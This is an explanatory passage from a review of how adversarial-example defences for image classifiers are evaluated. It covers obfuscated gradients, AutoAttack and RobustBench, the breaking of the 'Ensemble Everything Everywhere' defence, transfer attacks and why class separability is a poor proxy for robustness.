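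Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list. The checks catch known mistakes, and a new defence may need an attack designed for it.

### Defences that failed stronger tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, using the remedies above and 100 to 10,000 attack steps. Four of the defences, tested without added adversarial training, fell to 0% accuracy.

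The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a noise budget of about 8/255. Na and colleagues trained their network on one-step noise and on stored multi-step noise from another network, and it kept only 15% accuracy at about half that budget. Avoiding obfuscated gradients is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

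Researchers keep proposing defences that later fail. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and doesn't protect against types of attack left out of training.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, as it did more recently for the defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". This defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds random changes and uses several layers of the network to classify the result. A rule called CrossMax then adjusts the layers' scores and takes the third highest for each class, which is meant to stop a few fooled layers from determining the prediction.

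Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its developers' code. They measured its accuracy on 100 test images from each dataset, with a budget of 8/255, and strengthened their attack in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
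| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD noise made with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, another loss and other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Ordinary PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because PGD's many steps partly averaged out the randomness. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the noise. The attack then used the finished noise against the complete defence, so the test did not weaken the defence. With only 100 images, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but the total fall of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 could not.

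An existing check would have revealed the problem earlier. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every image is guaranteed to have an error within the budget. A sound attack should find all of these errors, but the attack from the original evaluation found only 60%.

Attacks need checking as well. An earlier version of this evaluation had a bug that made some of the noise ten times larger than the budget allowed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues corrected the results and recommend saving the attacked images, then using a separate program to measure the noise and classify the images.

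### AutoAttack and public benchmarks

AutoAttack remains the standard test. It runs four attacks: two versions of APGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest noise that changes the prediction; and Square, which needs no gradients. Evaluators don't have to choose step sizes, so they are less likely to weaken the test by accident.

In networks without masking, the extra attacks may add almost nothing. Pan found that running FAB and Square after the two APGD attacks changed the robust accuracy of healthy networks by at most 0.02 percentage points. PGD-20 with five restarts also ranked images by difficulty almost exactly as AutoAttack did (rank correlation 0.984). A well-run PGD test can therefore identify nearly the same vulnerable images as AutoAttack if the network's gradients are useful.

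RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences under the same limits on the noise. Pan and Yao point out that its entries use different network architectures, training times and amounts of extra data. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the training method is better. Their benchmark holds the architecture and most training settings fixed and bans extra data.

The choice of attack can change how training methods rank. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method LIET reached 55.97% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 54.17% for PGD training with averaged weights. Under AutoAttack, LIET was slightly behind, with 49.99% against 50.49%. Pan and Yao conclude that PGD alone may overestimate robustness.

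Averages can also hide a masked network. Over three runs, ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, had a mean accuracy of 47.2% under PGD-50 and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25.3 points. These figures fit two healthy runs at about 47% under AutoAttack and one failed run at about 3%. By the same calculation, the failed run scored about 47% under PGD-10, 42% under PGD-20 and 37% under PGD-50. This continuing fall would have been obvious in that run's results, but the average largely hides it.

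Papers on new defences now often report some of these checks alongside AutoAttack. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) considers the number of steps, the strength of the attack and whether attacks with access to the network beat those without it. An unusual defence also needs to be tested with attacks adapted to its design, as the Ensemble Everything Everywhere case shows.

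### Noise made against another network

An attacker without access to a network can compute noise against a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Evaluators use such transferred noise to check for gradient masking. Noise computed against the network itself should normally do more damage, so if the transferred noise does more, this suggests that the network's own gradients are misleading.

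Kurakin and colleagues found early evidence that one-step noise transfers between networks better than multi-step noise. They trained four ImageNet networks, three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4, and attacked 1,000 images at ε = 16. They kept only the attacked images that fooled the network used to make the noise. Across the twelve pairings, an average of 54% of the FGSM images also fooled the other network, compared with 39% for the basic iterative method.

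Much of this difference comes from the selection. FGSM fooled its own network on fewer images, and these were presumably the easier ones, which other networks would also tend to get wrong. Without the selection, average error rates on the other network were 51% for FGSM and 46% for the iterative method. These rates include images that the network would have misclassified anyway, about 22% for Inception v3. For one pair of Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of training images, the error rates were 52% and 51%.

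FGSM kept a clearer lead when an error counted only if the true class was missing from the network's five best guesses. By this stricter measure, average error rates without the selection were 26% for FGSM and 17% for multi-step noise. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that multi-step noise may fit the details of one network too closely, though they didn't test this. FGSM noise is also usually larger, which may help it transfer. Comparing both kinds of noise on the same images and at equal Euclidean length would separate these explanations.

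Multi-step noise can transfer very well between similar networks. Against Ensemble Everything Everywhere, PGD noise made against a version with a plain average in place of CrossMax worked better than PGD noise made against the defence itself. Whether one-step or multi-step noise transfers better therefore depends on the networks as well as the attack. Even when FGSM noise transfers well, FGSM is not an adequate test if the evaluator has full access.

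### What class separability tells an evaluator

High class separability shows that the noises made for images of the same class share some pattern, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. If a researcher multiplies every noise by −1, a linear probe can reach the same accuracy by reversing its weights, even though, where the loss is nearly linear, noise that raised the loss now lowers it. Shrinking every noise to a hundredth of its size would also leave the classes equally separable but make the noise almost harmless.

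For the same reason, the similar separability of noise from 5, 10 and 100 PGD steps doesn't mean that the three attacks are equally strong. Extra steps probably made little difference to robust accuracy on the two networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, because PGD usually defeats standard networks completely and plateaus on PGD-trained ones. Repeating the comparison on a collapsed FGSM-trained network would show whether separability stays the same when the number of steps strongly affects robust accuracy. The comparison also didn't include one-step noise, so it doesn't support replacing PGD with FGSM.

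Other properties of an attack are also unreliable substitutes for robust accuracy. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, using PGD with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Durgule then attacked the networks with a budget of 0.1 and measured the cosine between successive gradients. Early in the attack, the cosine averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, but their robust accuracies at the attack's budget were similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%.

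Durgule also argues that the loss during an attack can't distinguish robust networks from weaker ones, but the evidence for this is less convincing. The two networks had similar losses at a budget of 0.1, where their robust accuracies were also similar. The large difference in accuracy, 8.4% against 68.2%, appeared at a budget of 0.2, but Durgule compares it with losses measured at 0.1.

Noise that looks meaningful to people can mislead in the same way. Attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere could give a blank image recognisable features of the chosen class. Its developers took this as a sign of robustness, but stronger attacks still reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 11%.

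If a network classifies FGSM-attacked images better than clean ones, a linear probe can test whether the noise contains a simple label signal, which would support label leaking as an explanation. The evaluator would still need PGD and other attacks to measure robustness. FGSM is a useful first test because it needs only one gradient per image, and low accuracy under it is enough to reject a claim of robustness.

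Zhang and colleagues report no straightforward way to use separability to improve attacks or defences. They suggest that it might lead to stronger universal noise, since much of the pattern seems to depend little on the individual image. Testing that idea would mean measuring how many new images the noise fools, which can't be predicted from probe accuracy.
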